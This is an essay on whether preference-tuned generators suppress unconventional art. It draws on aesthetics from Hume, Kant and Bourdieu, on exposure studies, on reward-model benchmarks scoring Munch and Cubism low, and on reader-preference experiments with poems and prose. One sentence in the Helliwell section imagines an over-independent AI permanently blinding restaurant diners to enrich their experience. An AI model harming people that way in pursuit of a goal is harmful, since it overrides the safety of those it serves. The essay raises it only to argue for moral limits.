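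Anthony Savile, in *The Test of Time* (1982), argues that a work's survival alone proves little. A work passes his test only if it holds people's attention for a long time, under an appropriate interpretation, and for reasons that lie in the work. A picture that stayed famous only as an investment would fail. He ties the appropriate interpretation to what the work could have meant in its own time. The argument from rejected works needs this condition, because it seems harsh to call the first audience's judgement mistaken if that audience had no way of understanding the work. By Savile's standard, *The Rite of Spring* has a weaker claim to have passed than its popularity suggests, since the legend of the riot has helped to keep people interested.

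The test also can't show that a work lacks merit. Passing it gives a work some claim to merit, but a work that disappears may fail only because it never had a second audience.

### If recognition creates the value

Sociologists explain the same reversals without supposing that anyone discovered merit that others had missed. Pierre Bourdieu argued in "The Production of Belief" (1977) and *The Rules of Art* (1992) that the artist makes the object, but a field of dealers, critics, curators, teachers and rival artists creates its value. They compete for the authority to decide what counts as good art, and Bourdieu called the recognition they confer "consecration". On Hume's account, Durand-Ruel saw merit in Monet's work that the jurors did not, whereas on Bourdieu's he helped to create its value by staking his money and his name on it.

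Bourdieu also described the avant-garde as an economy in reverse. Where artists work mainly for other artists, quick commercial success can damage a reputation and early failure with the public can improve it. This offers a plausible mechanism for Li's idea that movements need rejection. In his lectures on Manet at the Collège de France (1998–2000), Bourdieu added that Manet's revolution shaped how people now look at pictures, so that we struggle to see why *Olympia* caused a scandal. If he is right, our approval of the painting is partly a result of Manet's influence, so it isn't an independent check on the judgement of 1865.

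The philosopher George Dickie's institutional theory, which is sometimes taken to support the same conclusion, concerns what makes something art rather than what makes it good. In *Art and the Aesthetic* (1974), Dickie proposed that an object is art if someone acting on behalf of the art world has conferred on it the status of a candidate for appreciation. That could explain how Duchamp's urinal came to be art, but a candidate for appreciation can still be terrible.

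If acceptance does make a work valuable, though, the Parisians who disliked *Olympia* made no mistake, and a reward model fitted to their judgements would have measured its value at the time correctly. Only the first half of Li's phrase, "right about then, wrong about history", would apply, because the value that came with later acceptance did not yet exist in 1865.

One objection to preference optimization remains, but it concerns possible futures. What a field comes to value depends partly on which works exist for somebody to champion. If a public might have come to love U, the unconventional picture of the earlier examples, and tuning removes U, the public will probably go on enjoying C and, by its own standards, will have lost nothing. An objector who thinks acceptance creates value therefore can't complain that later audiences will get worse art. She has to value the openness of the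 process for its own sake, or object to who controls it. In 1874 the jury, the dealers and the critics could all disagree, and a painter refused by one could try another. That would be harder if a few reward models shaped most new pictures, and this complaint would hold even if those models favoured excellent work.

The strong form of the premise, that there is nothing to know about a work's merit beyond its recognition, is doubtful. People in the field give reasons for their judgements and sometimes change their minds after another look, which would be odd if the premise were true. Bourdieu's account of how people come to believe in a work doesn't settle whether the belief is true. Ginsburgh's study of piano competitions is good evidence that verdicts influence reputations, but the effect was small enough that how well the pianists played could still matter a great deal.

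### Seeing a picture often

Psychologists can test one part of this dispute, whether people come to like art simply by seeing it. Cutting (2003) took 66 Impressionist works from Caillebotte's collection and matched each with another by the same painter, similar in subject, style and date. He and an assistant counted 4,232 reproductions of the 132 pictures in 980 books in Cornell University's libraries. The counts per picture ranged from two for the most obscure to 282 for Renoir's *Bal du Moulin de la Galette*. Viewers chose the picture they liked better in each pair.

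| Viewers | Pairs shown | Choices for the more reproduced picture |
|---|---|---|
| 166 students | 66 | 59% |
| 19 faculty members and graduate students | 25 | 57% |
| 112 students, a year later | 25 | 58% |
| 63 children aged 6 to 9 | 24 | 51% |
| 116 students, after classroom showings | 51 | 48% |

The first group said they recognized under 3% of the pictures, and the preference was just as strong among students who never visited museums. The preference was also stronger where the gap in reproductions was larger. But publishers may reproduce some pictures more often because those pictures are better, and the viewers may have noticed the same merits. The children's results are evidence against this explanation, but they aren't decisive, since children also lack the practice that Hume thought a judge needs.

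The classroom showings are better evidence. During 21 lectures, Cutting showed the less reproduced picture of each pair four times and the other once, for about two seconds each time and without comment. Students then chose the more reproduced picture 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the same pairs in the first group. The pictures' quality had not changed. The groups were classes two years apart and were not randomly assigned, but the shift appeared in 41 of 50 pairs.

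A few seconds of viewing, spread over a term, could thus affect a reward model considerably. Tuning with β = 0.1 multiplies a picture's odds against its rival by about 17 if 57% of raters prefer it, and divides them by about 2.2 if 48% do.

The French state accepted only part of Caillebotte's bequest, which allowed a further comparison. The works from his collection that are now in the Musée d'Orsay appeared in Cornell's books about 50 times on average, and the others about 10 times. Students preferred the Orsay works to their matched partners 53% of the time, and the others 42% of the time. Once Cutting adjusted for how often the pictures appeared in print, being in the Orsay made no difference. This pattern is what one would expect if an official decision in the 1890s was still influencing students' taste a century later through reproductions, though the state may have chosen the better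 works to begin with.

Cutting concluded that exposure helps to *maintain* a canon. He suspected that historical accident plays a large part in forming one, but did not try to prove it. Nearly all his pictures were by painters who were already famous, so his results can't show that exposure would make people like a work they had hated, or a bad one.

According to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) doubted Cutting's findings because all of his paintings were of high quality. They followed his basic procedure with paintings that, Hyperallergic's *Bad Art Definitely Bad, Science Confirms* reports, included works by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais and by Thomas Kinkade, an American who sold enormous numbers of pictures of glowing cottages. Improbable Research's *"Mere Exposure to Bad Art" and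 The Museum of Bad Art* (2013) quotes their own summary that "mere exposure to bad art makes people like it less".

This result is a problem for the view that a field could make people love anything by repeating it. It is weaker evidence that exposure helps people recognize quality, because Kinkade's pictures differ from Millais's in many ways besides merit, and some viewers may already have learned to look down on Kinkade's. Cutting also mentions a 1972 experiment by Philip Brickman and colleagues in which exposure could raise or lower liking for abstract paintings, depending on whether the first response was favorable. If exposure strengthens people's first reactions, more visits to *Olympia* would have made the crowd dislike it more.

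Meskin and colleagues had also considered another painter, Armen Eloyan, for the bad paintings, but they dropped him after they came to like his pictures. They reasoned that if the pictures had been bad, they should have started to like them less. This makes the result partly circular, because the effect under study helped to decide which pictures counted as bad. It is also a small case of delayed recognition among philosophers, and a reward model trained on their first reactions would have scored Eloyan's pictures low.

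The two sets of results are compatible. Exposure may raise liking for pictures above some level of quality and lower it for those below. People would then come to tell good work from bad over time, roughly as Hume expected, while which of the many good works became famous would depend on luck and publicity. A developer could test this by showing raters the same pictures over several weeks and recording how their liking changes. If Meskin and colleagues are right, a steady rise from a low early score would be a promising sign of quality that a single round of votes can't detect.

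### Kant on original nonsense

In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant argues that a hundred people praising a poem can't oblige anyone else to find it beautiful, because each person has to judge for herself. He describes a young poet who thinks his poem is beautiful although his friends and the public disagree. The poet changes his mind only later, when practice has sharpened his judgement. For Kant, then, a later judgement is better only if the person making it has become a better judge, however many people share it.

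Kant also explains why novelty can't be the whole aim. He makes originality the first property of genius, but since there can be "original nonsense", he adds that the products of genius must be exemplary. An exemplary work isn't itself an imitation, but other people can use it as a standard. A page of random letters is original but can't serve as a standard. The same would be true of most of an algorithm's output if it rewarded only difference, as novelty search does, and nothing else narrowed the possibilities.

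Raters comparing two pictures can see that one is strange, but they can hardly tell whether other artists will learn from it. Evidence of this influence can appear before the public accepts the work. By 1874 several younger painters had learned from Manet, about sixteen years before the state accepted *Olympia*. A developer who wanted early signs of exemplary work might therefore do better to ask artists what they would like to build on than to ask visitors what they like. But artists can also turn down a colleague's best-known picture, as the Cubists did with Duchamp's.

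Critics of preference training can't easily rely on Kant, however, because he says that taste clips the wings of genius, and that if an artist must sacrifice one of them in a work, it should be genius. But by taste he means a judgement the artist exercises while working, which is quite different from a majority vote on the finished picture.

### Helliwell's case for partial alignment

The philosopher Alice Helliwell applies these questions to AI. The value alignment problem is how to make AI systems share human values, and people usually discuss it in terms of moral values. In *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem* (2024), Helliwell argues that the problem as usually stated also covers aesthetic values, and that we should not want full alignment with those. She offers this as support for Martin Peterson's "moderate" thesis that AI systems should share some human values but not all.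 Guo and colleagues cite her paper as an earlier warning about alignment and creativity.

In *Alice Helliwell* (2025), an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, Helliwell says that people are sometimes poor judges of what is good for them. She argues that a system that always supplied the art we think we want would deprive us of "the possibility for things like Van Gogh". A host had brought up Van Gogh, along with *The Rite of Spring*. The historical part of her case therefore depends on later admirers of such work having been right, which is the assumption this section began with.

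Misalignment alone does not produce anything valuable. Helliwell notes that some image classifiers rely more on texture than on shape, while people do the reverse, so a system might infer from our fondness for landscapes that we like green. It might also have a different threshold for boredom and keep producing nearly identical pictures. Her more promising example is the weirdness of early AI images, such as their extra fingers and misplaced features. She argues that people found these interesting partly because no human artist would fail in that way. Preference optimization would probably remove such faults. We can use Hume's test to ask whether the fascination reflected a new aesthetic value or a joke that wore off.

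One of the podcast's hosts objected that innovative art may appeal to values people already hold, such as beauty or complexity, and show them a new way of meeting them. A fully aligned system would then pursue the same values and could arrive at *The Rite* by itself. Helliwell replied that a system has to infer our values from our preferences and behavior, and before such a work succeeds we don't behave as though we value it. She would concede the point if someone could explain how a system would find values we are unaware of.

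Her reply is convincing for a reward model trained on single votes, but less so for other kinds of evidence, such as changes in liking after repeated viewing. Some of the relevant values are not hidden either. People who subscribe to a new music series expect to dislike part of it, and would complain if the programmers played only what they already enjoyed. A system that respected this wish would sometimes give them work they disliked, and would be more aligned with their values for doing so. Helliwell may have shown only that it is undesirable to align a system with present preferences, which are narrower than aesthetic values.

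Helliwell accepts that moral values should limit aesthetic freedom. She imagines a system with too much independence that learns about restaurants where people dine in the dark to heighten their other senses, then permanently damages people's sight to enrich the experience. But a rule that systems should follow present morals strictly and present taste loosely would not have protected *Olympia*, because many of the Parisians who jeered at it objected on moral grounds to its depiction of a naked prostitute.

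## How image reward models score unconventional pictures and historical paintings

Researchers can check whether unconventional pictures score low by running open reward models on them. Guo and colleagues ran the fullest test so far, which they presented at ICML in 2026. They use the terms "wide-spectrum aesthetics" and "anti-aesthetics" for pictures that deliberately depart from what most people find attractive, for example through clashing colors, odd proportions or a bleak mood.

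### Requests for ugly pictures

The researchers took 300 random captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with descriptions. For each caption, they picked two to four of 12 visual qualities, such as lighting, color and detail, and looked up how a guide for human raters described a bad result for each. A language model then rewrote the caption to include those faults, producing, in one case, a caption for a dark, fragmented and unfinished-looking train. Image generators made one picture from the original caption and another from the rewritten one, and a second language model judged which picture fitted the rewritten caption better. Its agreement with human judges had a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

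A reward model passes this test if it scores the better-fitting picture higher for the rewritten caption. The table also includes two models, BLIP-L and CLIP-L, that learned to match pictures with captions and had no preference training. AUROC measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, and 0.5 is chance.

| Scorer | Chose the better-fitting picture | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
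| BLIP-L (no preference training) | 96.5% | 0.888 |
| CLIP-L (no preference training) | 91.3% | 0.810 |
| GPT-5-Chat (general-purpose model) | 85.3% | – |
| PickScore | 85.1% | 0.713 |
| HPS | 83.5% | 0.650 |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | 0.709 |
| MPS | 70.6% | 0.580 |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | 0.385 |

HPSv3, the reward model by Ma and colleagues, was wrong more often than right. In one pair, the caption described a noisy, badly lit picture. HPSv3 gave 0.17 to the picture that matched and 11.56 to the clean one that did not. Guo and colleagues argue that the captions were not too hard to understand, since BLIP-L and CLIP-L did well. Several of the reward models began as versions of CLIP, so preference training is the most likely cause of their worse performance.

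The reward models' results vary widely. PickScore did about as well as GPT-5-Chat, so learning from human votes doesn't inevitably lead to low scores for unconventional work. Within the HPS family, each later version did worse. This may be because the later versions fit general taste more closely, but they also differ in their data and design, and the test can't separate these causes.

The accuracy figures can mislead because the judge nearly always chose the stranger picture, the one made from the rewritten caption. Guo and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine accuracy on one kind of answer with how many of those answers a model finds. For most scorers, the accuracy and F1 figures together imply that the stranger picture was the right answer in roughly nine pairs out of ten. A program that always chose it, without reading the caption, would score about 90% and beat every reward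 model in the table. The test therefore mostly measures how far a preference for polish outweighs the caption. BLIP-L's F1 score of 0.972 doesn't fit this pattern. It would mean the stranger picture was right in little more than 60% of pairs, so one of BLIP-L's published figures may be a mistake.

A more basic objection is that a blurred, noisy picture isn't avant-garde just because a rating guide lists blur and noise as faults. Avant-garde artists break conventions for a purpose, and a list of two to four faults doesn't supply one. The pairs also fail to isolate style, because blur and noise are usually faults of craft, and a rater who marks them down might welcome an unconventional picture made with more skill. The test does show that some reward models penalize a picture for having exactly the qualities the user asked for. That matters for an artist who wants those qualities, but it is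 a failure to follow instructions and provides little evidence about art that nobody has yet thought to request.

A test on emotions was more tightly controlled. The researchers generated happy faces and edited them to look sad, angry or afraid, trying to keep everything else the same. When the prompt described anger, HPSv3 scored the angry face above the happy one in only 19% of cases. The figure was 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP preferred the face that matched the prompt in 96%, 79% and 95% of cases, respectively. Poor craft can't easily explain HPSv3's results. But sad and angry faces are among the oldest subjects in art, so the bias is against unpleasant content rather than unconventional work.

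Real photographs gave a similar result. On their conference poster, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) report a test with 2,928 photographs that deliberately use effects such as ghostly blur. HPSv3 scored a clean picture 5.9 points higher than these photographs, even though the clean picture fitted the description less well. For comparison, HPSv3's scores for ordinary generated pictures have a standard deviation of about 3.

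### *The Scream* and ten thousand other artworks

Guo and colleagues also scored historical art. A language model wrote a factual caption for each work, without interpretation, and the reward models scored the work against that caption. They compared the results with scores for pictures that Google's image generator Nano Banana made from the ordinary COCO captions. Those pictures averaged 12.1 on HPSv3, with a standard deviation of 2.98.

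Edvard Munch's *The Scream* (1893) scored 5.23, which is 2.3 standard deviations below that average. Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* (1904) scored 1.73, or 3.5 below. A portrait, a still life and a landscape on the same poster scored from −1.25 to −4.28, between 4.5 and 5.5 standard deviations below the average. The average and standard deviation come from one generator's pictures of everyday scenes, so these distances don't show how a painting would do in a vote against another painting.

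Guo and colleagues chose the three low-scoring works from LAPIS, a dataset of art images, to make a point, so the average for about 10,000 LAPIS artworks is more informative. The artworks averaged 5.86 on HPSv3, 2.1 standard deviations below the generated pictures, and ranked tenth of twelve alongside image generators. On some reward models, the artworks scored below the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and DALL-E mini, two early generators whose pictures now look crude.

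Munch's *The Scream* scores only 0.6 points below the average for LAPIS, a collection of artworks in many styles and genres. HPSv3 seems to score paintings low in general, and there is little sign that it penalizes this one for its distorted figure or lurid sky. A style penalty is more plausible for the Matisse, which scores about four points below the average.

People today admire both paintings, so a reward model that had learned present taste accurately would not give them low scores. If HPSv3 misjudges *The Scream*, it does so by the standards of 2026. The fault alleged in the historical argument is different: a reward model learns its contemporaries' taste correctly, but later generations disagree with that taste.

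This inference assumes that the people who admire Munch resemble the people who vote. Someone who had never seen *The Scream* might prefer a glossy sunset, and a famous painting might not win a blind comparison. Researchers could help settle the matter by comparing a reward model's scores with the human ratings in *LAPIS* (Maerten et al.), which describes 11,723 images selected with the help of art historians, each with an aesthetics score and information about the people who rated it. If people rated a painting highly and HPSv3 did not, the reward model would be at fault. If both rated it low, HPSv3's score would match popular taste, and the historical argument would apply after all.

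### Which styles the LAION predictor favors

An average over all paintings hides differences between styles. Taylor and colleagues examined these differences in LAION's aesthetic predictor, which was used to filter training images for early Stable Diffusion. They ran it on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern Western art. The table gives some of the WikiArt results.

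| Style | Works | Median score | Share scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | 10,733 | 5.87 | 39% |
| Impressionism | 13,060 | 5.89 | 38% |
| Cubism | 2,235 | 5.50 | 9% |
| Pop Art | 1,483 | 5.05 | 2% |
| Abstract Expressionism | 2,782 | 4.96 | 0.3% |

Cubism scores well below both Impressionism and Realism, although it is only a few decades younger than Impressionism and has hung in museums for generations. Unlike with Impressionism, it is plausible that many raters today don't like Cubism, whatever art historians think of it.

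The results for single artists are more extreme. Of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a French painter of city scenes, 208 scored at least 6.5, a cutoff researchers often use for high quality. Only one of Picasso's 762 works did, and none of Salvador Dalí's 479. Cortès painted in the twentieth century in an already familiar style, and his median of 7.09 is far above the median for Impressionism as a whole. Subject matter accounts for part of the gap between Cortès and Picasso, because cityscapes had the highest median of any genre in WikiArt and Picasso mostly painted other subjects.

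The 4,968 WikiArt paintings in the abstract genre had a median score of 4.94, and none reached 6. The cutoff of 5 that the makers of Stable Diffusion used would remove more than half of them. The stricter cutoff of 6.5 would remove all of them and all but one of the 865 modern works from the Metropolitan's collection. No work from the museum's departments of African, Egyptian, Islamic or ancient West Asian art passed the stricter cutoff. Those departments contain many three-dimensional objects, which the predictor tends to score low, so their results reflect the type of object as well as the culture that made it.

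### Why admired paintings might score low

Training data is an obvious possible cause. Taylor and colleagues found that about 60% of the images behind LAION's predictor came from the photography contest site, and another 34% were pictures that hobbyists had made with an early version of Stable Diffusion. Ma and colleagues built HPSv3's dataset of 1.08 million image–text pairs from the output of recent generators, pictures from Midjourney and high-quality real-world images. A reward model trained on few paintings has to extrapolate when it scores one, and brushwork may resemble the smears that a faulty generator leaves.

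This gap between photographs and paintings can't fully explain the scores from LAION's predictor, because realist and Impressionist paintings score quite well on it. It gives lower scores to pictures that depart from realistic depiction. A gap that affects nearly all paintings is more plausible for HPSv3, because its average score for LAPIS is so low. Scoring conventional academic pictures, such as Gérôme's, separately from the modernist ones would show how much of HPSv3's penalty depends on style.

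The instructions given to raters could also matter. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) tested seven scorers on 16,000 synthetic portraits and found that reward models inherit raters' bias towards attractive faces. ImageReward was less affected than the others, and the paper suggests this may be because its annotators' instructions put the least emphasis on personal or aesthetic preference. In Guo and colleagues' test, ImageReward did better than HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 but worse than PickScore, so instructions are at best part of the explanation for how the models differ. PickScore learned from people who had mostly written the prompts themselves, and someone who has asked for a murky picture is less likely to vote against it for being murky.

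Guo and colleagues blame the choice of raters and the filtering of their votes. They note that nearly 89% of HPSv3's annotators were between 18 and 40, which is younger than the general population, but there is no obvious reason why people of that age would dislike Munch. Their complaint about HPSv3's agreement filter is more convincing here, because a painting like *The Scream* probably divides people.

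Reward models may also favor whatever is common. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that they encode how frequent things are in the real world. In its experiments, optimizing pictures of diverse people for high HPS or ImageReward scores made the people in them increasingly White. This resembles typicality bias in text, and a similar bias in style would count against almost any new way of painting.

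The remedy for a low score depends on its cause. If HPSv3 scores *The Scream* low because it lacks data on paintings, developers could collect votes on them and retrain it. The retrained model would score Munch's painting fairly but might still reject an artist whom people will admire in 2080, because present votes don't record future taste. Repairing the faults that Guo and colleagues found would therefore not solve the historical problem.

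HPSv3's scores for paintings do bear on the historical argument in one way, by suggesting that reward models tend to give low scores when they have to extrapolate to unfamiliar work. A new kind of picture would probably score low too, before any rater had seen it. Guo and colleagues also point out that a generator tuned on such scores will learn to avoid these styles, whatever the reason for the scores. This is their best reply to the objection that reward models were never meant for paintings, because people do ask generators for paintings and the scores then affect what they get.

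### What tuned generators do with the same requests

To see how much of this reaches the output, Guo and colleagues compared ten generators from several families. For each generator, the table gives the share of requests in which the judge found that the picture made from the rewritten caption fitted that caption better than the picture made from the original caption. The last two columns give average HPSv3 scores against the original caption. The scores for ordinary requests come from subtracting the reported change in score.

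| Generator | Success rate | HPSv3, ordinary request | HPSv3, rewritten request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 56.0% | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux (Flux Dev, tuned further) | 36.3% | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| PrefFlux (Flux Dev, tuned further) | 59.7% | 13.0 | 10.2 |
| Flux Krea | 78.3% | 12.1 | 7.7 |
| SDXL | 71.7% | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Playground | 58.0% | 11.3 | 7.1 |
| SD3.5M | 70.7% | 11.7 | 6.5 |
| SD3.5M, tuned on GenEval | 72.3% | 11.5 | 6.6 |
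| SD3.5M, tuned on PickScore | 68.7% | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| Nano Banana | 99.0% | 12.1 | 2.7 |

DanceFlux is the clearest case of damage. When the prompt called for something ugly, the score of its pictures fell by only 1.1 points, and in almost two thirds of cases the picture fitted the request no better than the one made from the ordinary caption. But PrefFlux, also tuned from Flux Dev, succeeded slightly more often than Flux Dev. Tuning SD3.5M on PickScore lowered its success rate by two points, which could easily be due to chance, although its pictures remained much more polished than those of the untuned version. Tuning on GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains what the prompt specified, made little difference. The amount of harm evidently depends on the reward and the strength of the tuning, as the formula for the tuned model suggests.

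Nano Banana suggests that one model can make both conventionally pleasing pictures and unusual ones. On ordinary requests its HPSv3 score was about the same as Flux Dev's, so its default pictures suit conventional taste about as well, and it also carried out 99% of the rewritten requests. Its training is not public, so we can't tell whether Google used a better reward, weaker tuning or a more capable model.

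The researchers then took ugly pictures that Nano Banana had successfully made and used Flux Krea and DanceFlux to rework them with the same rewritten captions. Both models made the pictures more conventional, and HPSv3 scores rose by 2.2 points with Flux Krea and 3.1 with DanceFlux. DanceFlux therefore moves away from an ugly picture even when it starts with one, as well as failing to produce one itself.

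The problems affected content as well as style. When asked for an angry face, DanceFlux scored 0.27 on BLIP's measure of how well the emotion came across, against 0.51 for Flux Dev, although DanceFlux did better with happy faces. In a set of prompts for social criticism, which Guo and colleagues call "Image New Speak" after Orwell's *1984*, DanceFlux turned an anti-war scene into a clean picture with a faintly happy mood. HPSv3 gave that picture 15.0, its highest score for any generator's version. On the poster, HPSv3 scored DanceFlux's picture above Flux Krea's in all 20 pairs. Guo and colleagues declined to measure how critical the pictures were, because they believe nobody can do so objectively, and published them for readers to judge. They also suspect that DanceFlux is overfitted to reward models, so its high scores may not reflect what people would choose.

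### Loss of diversity across styles

Failure to follow an odd request is one symptom of a broader loss of diversity. Chen, Hu and colleagues call this loss "preference mode collapse" in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper at the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference. They wrote 3,200 prompts to compare Flux Dev with versions tuned on HPSv2.1, with 800 prompts each for variety in people's faces, artistic style, layout and photographic tone.

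Flux Dev scored 0.179 on a measure of style coverage, where higher means more varied. Tuning with DanceGRPO, the method behind DanceFlux, lowered this to 0.130, and another method, Flow-GRPO, lowered it by three quarters, to 0.044. A developer watching only the reward would have seen improvement, because the HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.310 to 0.361 with DanceGRPO and to 0.367 with Flow-GRPO. But faces became more alike, tones became less varied, and the pictures matched their prompts less well. Requests for black-and-white or dimly lit pictures produced the same bright look as other requests.

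Chen and colleagues traced the problem to the reward model's high scores for smooth, glossy pictures. Adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered a glossy picture's score, bringing it closer to people's opinion of the picture. Their method learns a similar correction, as a small shift in how the reward model represents the prompt, and then tunes the generator on the corrected score. Style coverage rose to 0.253, above that of Flux Dev before this tuning. Another method, SRPO, also exceeded Flux Dev, at 0.234. So tuning on human preferences can widen a generator's range of styles, at least on this benchmark, which Chen and colleagues designed themselves.

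The benchmark's prompts all specify existing styles, so the paper measures how much past art a tuned generator can still reproduce. A generator could get a perfect score by reproducing every known movement without adding anything new. Losing these styles could still matter for originality, because artists often start from older work, as Manet did from Titian.

### Opinionated models and the pleasing default

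Krea, which developed Flux Krea with Black Forest Labs, deliberately rejected averaged taste. Guo and colleagues report that its team found systematic biases in popular aesthetic reward models and argued that averaging people's preferences leads to a compromise that satisfies nobody. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* describes the resulting model as "opinionated" and says it avoids the oversaturated "AI look". Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* explains that the first stage of training aims for breadth, while in the later stage "mode collapse becomes intentional".

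Flux Krea was deliberately narrowed to a particular taste, yet it did best in its family at making pictures outside that taste. Guo and colleagues suggest this may be because it started from a raw version of Flux with no preference tuning and received only light tuning afterwards, or because a particular taste did less damage than a general one. Their comparison can't separate these explanations. Krea's stated aim is better photorealism, which is not an avant-garde taste. Its approach is still useful because several models with different tastes would give unusual work several chances, as dealers and independent exhibitions did in Paris. Krea AI's *Krea 2*, the successor, comes in two versions, one of them a raw base model that the company recommends for further training because it is "diverse and highly malleable".

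Most people who ask for a picture of a dog probably want an attractive one, and a pleasing default serves them well. Guo and colleagues accept this, but they would like users to be able to set how strongly general preferences apply. Some tools already offer similar control through negative guidance, in which a user describes what the picture should *not* look like and the generator steers away from it. Guo and colleagues found that this could make Flux Krea's pictures even less conventional than Nano Banana's, but it required careful adjustment.

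Defaults may still influence people who never ask for anything unusual. Guo and colleagues describe what they call "reversed alignment", in which users come to see the model's polished style as what good pictures look like and adjust their requests to match. In their account, polished pictures then fill the internet, shape the taste of future raters and enter the next round of preference data. Cutting found that a few seconds of exposure can change which painting students prefer, which makes the change in users' taste plausible. Nobody has yet shown that the full cycle occurs, and people may instead tire of the polished style. Enough people had tired of the AI look for a company to see a market for Flux Krea, which was made to avoid it.

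## What readers prefer, and what preference training does to generated writing

Language models learn from readers' choices, and experiments with poems and short prose passages show what some of those choices might be. In one of the best known, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) mixed poems by ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary American Dorothea Lasky, with imitations by ChatGPT-3.5. According to *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024), Porter and Machery used five lesser-known poems by each poet and the first five that ChatGPT produced when asked for a short poem in that poet's style. Readers rated ten of the hundred poems, half of them generated, on 14 qualities including beauty, rhythm and originality, and tended to prefer the generated ones. In a separate experiment, readers who tried to tell the two kinds apart did slightly worse than chance.

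About 90% of the participants read poetry no more than a few times a year. Porter and Machery think the participants preferred the generated poems partly because they were easier to follow. When participants explained their guesses about authorship, they complained more often that the human poems didn't make sense. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to score easy poems higher, which would count against any new kind of poem that takes effort to understand.

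Davis judged the generated poems banal, which is a matter of taste, but he also counted their verse forms. He set aside one that copied the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. Of the other 49, all but two alternate stressed and unstressed syllables, and all but six use the same few rhyme schemes. Even the imitations of Walt Whitman and Allen Ginsberg rhyme, although both poets are famous for verse without rhyme or regular meter. The experiment doesn't show that preference tuning caused this sameness, because it included no untuned model for comparison.

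Davis also suspects that the choice of poets affected the ratings. Most of the ten did not write for a mass audience, and he thinks Longfellow, Kipling or Frost might have been rated higher against the machine's poems. If so, the readers were rejecting difficult poems, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote them.

Readers did much the same long before language models existed. For *Practical Criticism* (1929), the critic I. A. Richards gave his students thirteen unsigned poems. Davis quotes George Orwell's account of the results, in which students praised some bombast by Alfred Noyes and showed little enthusiasm for a sonnet by John Donne, whose reputation was then at its height. Scores from a reward model trained on their votes would have conflicted with the literary opinion of the time, so a low score for a difficult poem need not mean that present and future taste differ. Gerard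 Manley Hopkins is closer to a case of delayed recognition. Most of his poems first appeared in 1918, almost thirty years after his death, and one student called the Hopkins poem in the test the worst he had ever read.

### Trained writers and general readers

Better-trained raters might be an answer. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) collected 10,920 judgments from two groups, 28 people from leading American master's programs in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers. Each judgment compared a passage of up to 450 words by one of the trained writers with a passage by a language model, both imitating the same award-winning author, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. Raters chose the better-written passage or the one closer to the author's style, without knowing which was the model's.

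In the first round, the researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro a prompt with 20 sample passages and a description of the author's style. In the second, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors, making a separate model for each. Kappa in the table measures how much readers agreed about quality.

| Method and readers | Chose AI for quality (odds ratio) | Chose AI for style (odds ratio) | Kappa, quality |
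|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, trained writers | 27% (0.13) | 29% (0.16) | 0.41 |
| Prompt only, general readers | 57% (1.82) | 51% (1.06) | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned, trained writers | 58% (1.87) | 74% (8.16) | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned, general readers | 70% (5.42) | 80% (16.65) | 0.12 |

The odds ratios look more extreme than the vote percentages because they divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. The first-round percentages are calculated from those ratios, and Chakrabarty and colleagues report the other percentages directly.

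A reward model would depend heavily on which readers' votes it was trained on. With β = 0.1, tuning on the trained writers' quality votes would divide the odds of the models' ordinary prose, relative to the human passages, by more than 20,000. Tuning on the general readers' votes would multiply those odds by roughly 20. But the general readers barely agreed with one another, so a developer who kept only near-unanimous comparisons would discard most of their votes.

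The second round shows that the trained writers objected to a style that further training could remove. In the first round, they were less likely to choose a passage the more confidently a detection program classified it as machine-written, and cliché density accounted for about 16% of that effect. The program caught 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning and generating a novel's worth of text cost a median of $81 per author. OpenAI had tuned GPT-4o on preferences long before this fine-tuning, so preference tuning had evidently not destroyed the model's ability to write in other ways.

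But everyone in this experiment, including the human writers, was imitating an assigned author, so a passage that broke with that author's manner would have lost on style, however good it was. The results therefore provide a good deal of evidence about whether a tuned model can recover an existing style, but very little about whether it can find a new one.

### Would expert raters be another jury?

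The trained writers would at least have penalized clichés, which the general readers did not seem to mind. This gives their judgments an advantage over an average of casual votes. The trained writers also agreed with one another far more often, though that may not be a sign of skill.

It could equally reflect shared schooling. All 28 came from writing programs in one country, and they also wrote the human passages, although nobody judged their own. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that several have since won fellowships, become editors at literary magazines or signed with major publishers. They describe the writers' judgments as carrying professional authority in the market. The painters on the Salon jury had much the same qualifications. To separate skill from schooling, researchers could ask panels from rival literary traditions to judge the same unconventional work. Agreement between editors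 of experimental magazines and graduates of mainstream programs, for example, would be better evidence of quality than either panel's verdict alone.

Real selection decisions offer a broader comparison of experts and crowds. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 317 million judgments on 2.8 million texts, in seven fields ranging from mathematics to jokes. These are choices people made in the course of ordinary life, so nobody was performing for a researcher. The collection has three kinds of judgment:

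- Gatekeeper verdicts, in which someone accepts or rejects a submission, such as a paper or a book proposal.
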